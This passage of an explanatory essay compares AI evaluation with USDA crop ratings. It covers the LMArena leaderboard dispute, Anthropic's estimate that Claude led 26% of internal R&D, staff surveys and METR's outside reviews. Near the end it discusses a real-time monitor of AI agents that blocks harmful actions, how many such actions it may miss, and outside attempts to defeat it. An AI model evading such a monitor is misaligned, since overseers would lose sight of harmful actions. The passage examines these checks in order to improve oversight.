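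LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of the two identical entries overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. LMArena's better argument is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, and the luck in the earlier votes doesn't affect them. It calculates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes inflate a score by about 11 points, and that the effect then fades to zero.

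Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation in which testing ten versions added about 100 points. LMArena objects that they chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. By the formula above, a gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a spread of 65 points. Elsewhere they give a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, which requires a spread of only 27 points. The simulation shows how selection works, but it is poor evidence of how much selection raised any real score.

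The two sides disagree more deeply about versions that really do differ. LMArena argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is good for users. Singh and colleagues worry that it finds the model best suited to Arena's voters. New votes can't settle this, because a version that wins by appealing to those voters' habits will keep winning. (Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and LMArena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.)

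Developers can also train models on data they get from the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. To measure the effect of such data, they trained models on a fixed amount of material and varied how much of it came from Arena. Raising Arena's share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little.

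LMArena replies that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by a judge model, so the result may not apply to human votes. That makes the finding more worrying for anyone who relies on judge models, because a change in training data more than doubled the score a judge model gave. The models may have become better at the kind of question people ask on Arena, but a buyer who took the score as a sign of general ability would have been misled.

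The crop forecasters' rule of testing a correction only on later seasons also applies to AI evaluation, and it matters more there because developers can start to exploit a judge's weakness as soon as it becomes known, while corn doesn't change when a forecaster publishes a formula. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. Publishing every score would let readers estimate the inflation, but only new votes or questions can remove it.

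### Some ratings never meet a harvest

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Unlike a crop, this work can't be weighed later to check the estimate, because the share depends on what "led" means and which pieces of work count.

Anthropic used a scale of automation levels proposed by Epoch AI. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, by Ho at Epoch AI, set out a way to track the automation of AI research. The levels run from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, where the AI counts as leading, it does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (collaboration) or above, and none was at AL5.

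IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic made the estimate:

1. It drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, of which 378 were the most detailed.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved.
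4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

If the 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. Weighting them by staff hours or computing power could give a very different figure. If 20 of the 98 had only just reached AL4, a slightly stricter judge would reduce the share to 21%. The share could also jump even if the improvement were gradual, because many tasks could cross the threshold at about the same time. The increase since February is hard to interpret unless the same judge graded both months by the same standard.

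Anthropic held a workshop where outside experts looked for weaknesses in its proposed measurements, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). According to the summary, outside verification of the 26% would require a method shared by several companies and a check of the judge model by a third party or another company's model. Using another company's model would guard against Claude favouring its own work, but not against mistakes both models make.

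Even a perfect judge couldn't fix another problem with the figure. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that measures such as the fraction of work done by AI don't account for how AI changes the work a company does. Suppose AI leads 10 of a team's 100 tasks. Because small experiments take less effort with AI, the team adds 20 of them and lets AI lead them all. AI now leads 30 of 120 tasks, or 25%, although people do the same work as before.

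### Asking the staff instead

Anthropic has also surveyed its own engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. They said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a later poll, from March 2026, in which 130 research staff estimated their output with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The median estimate was about four times their output without it.

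A 50% gain means 1.5 times as much, so the second figure is far higher. Better models probably explain some of the difference, but the surveys also measured different things. "Output" can include every extra experiment, however minor, while an employee asked about productivity may think only of useful work. With 130 answers, chance is unlikely to move the median far. A larger danger is that colleagues who use the same tools overestimate them in the same way, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

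METR (2026) raised similar concerns in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It criticised the sample size of a staff survey and the detail and framing of the questions, and noted that answers to such surveys tend to be poorly calibrated.

Although AI has no equivalent of a harvest, other outcomes can test parts of a claim about it. If AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, for example, the company's models should be improving faster. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending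 on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

This supports the view that AI is contributing a lot, but it doesn't confirm the 26%. If Claude had done 26% of the work instantly and nothing else had changed, the remaining 74% would have taken 74% of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. A doubling would also need large gains on other tasks, such as those on which people and Claude collaborate. It could be just as compatible with an estimate that Claude led 10% or 40% of the work.

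Some labels can also be checked directly against records. Anthropic compared a model's descriptions of coding sessions with logged activity and found over 90% agreement on which sessions changed code. That is useful evidence about the labels, but the logs can't be used to check who led the project.

Evaluators can even create outcomes by planting cases whose answer they know. This helps when evaluating a monitor, because the number of actions it blocks doesn't show how many harmful ones it missed. In August 2026, Anthropic's real-time monitor of its own AI agents blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or roughly 21,000. If every block was justified, the monitor missed about 2,400 harmful actions if it catches 90% of them, and about 21,000 if it catches half. The Korean summary therefore lists a published detection rate for known misbehaviour and independent attempts to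 defeat the monitor as what outsiders would need. Evaluators can measure that rate with planted cases if the cases resemble the misbehaviour that agents really attempt.

### Nobody has measured AI's acreage

USDA knows how many acres of corn each state plants, and the figures usually change slowly. An evaluator who wants a test to reflect the work people give AI has much worse information. The most detailed figures come from individual companies, which have data only on their own customers.

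The mix of tasks can change within months. Anthropic reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. It attributes the fall partly to coding work moving to its API, through which other software uses Claude. On the API, the ten most common tasks rose to 33% of use, The Decoder reports. A test weighted to match one of these services could therefore misrepresent the other.

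The Decoder also reports what people used Claude.ai for. The last column of the table shows an invented model's success rate for each use.

| Purpose | Earlier share of use | Later share of use | Invented success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 46% | 45% | 50% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% | 60% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% | 90% |

The model's weighted average falls from 61% to 59%, even though the model does each kind of task as well as before. A developer that had slightly improved its model in the meantime might see no progress.

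The method of counting AI use also keeps changing. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI, so it began to sample more data and added a program that labels what each conversation produces. When the method and the mix of uses change together, it's hard to tell how much of a measured shift is real. USDA would have the same problem if it changed its definition of an acre while farmers were switching crops.

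The choice remains when we measure resources instead of conversations. In one week of July 2026, safety research used 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, but 12% of the part used for AI-led work. Anthropic also notes that safety research often needs less computing power than training leading models, so neither percentage measures its whole safety effort.

Still, uncertain weights can change the order of two systems only when each is better at something. A system that is better at work, personal tasks and coursework comes out ahead under any set of weights. For example, if system A's success rate is ten points higher at work, system B's is ten points higher at personal tasks, and they tie on coursework, then A leads by 1.1 points overall with the earlier shares in the table and by 0.3 with the later ones. If personal use overtakes work, B will lead. Readers can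 see this and apply their own weights if the evaluator publishes the separate results. USDA's state ratings already let readers do this for corn.

### Who does the rating

Some crop reporters farm, and a farmer with corn to sell would gain if a low rating pushed up the price. But no single reporter has much influence. If the 1,770 or so replies in an average week all counted equally, a reporter who marked a county down by ten points would lower the national figure by less than 0.01 points. Distorting that figure noticeably would take a large group acting together, or a bias that most reporters share.

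Federal law requires NASS to keep individual answers confidential. This protects the people who supply them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking individual reports. Outsiders can still check the published ratings against the harvest.

An AI developer that rates its own product has far more control over the result. For the 26% estimate, Anthropic supplied the work records, the model being rated and the judge, and it decided what to publish. This doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, and it isn't obvious whether a company would want the number to be higher or lower. A high figure may impress investors, while a low one may suggest that the company needs fewer safety precautions. An outsider therefore can't correct for self-interest by subtracting a few points.

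Outside evaluators help, but they depend on the companies for access. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it free access to models. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version of METR's study of research speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

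That is a reasonable commercial and safety concern, but readers have to take more on trust than they do with NASS, because no later outcome will settle the question. METR, however, kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

METR's access also led it to a different judgement from the company's. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger from automated research was low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside rater who can disagree in public is valuable even when the company pays some of the costs.

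Other outside tests need less cooperation. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a version of AutomationBench, a set of 657 office tasks that the software company Zapier based on real patterns of use. The AI system works in 40 simulated business applications, and a program checks their final state, so no one has to judge the results. The test also records broken business rules, and every model tested at launch broke some. But this method works only for tasks whose correct end state somebody can specify in advance, which excludes the tree-care advertisement and most research.

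An evaluator that is independent of developers can still be hard to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation. Evaluators keep questions secret so that developers can't train on the answers, but this also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions or a biased selection. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing old questions after replacing them, or by letting a second organisation inspect the current ones in confidence.

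In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes something similar for its internal figures. It would host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify Anthropic's safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the 26% figure. If they graded the same sample of tasks separately before comparing results, the spread of their answers would show how much that figure depends on the grader.
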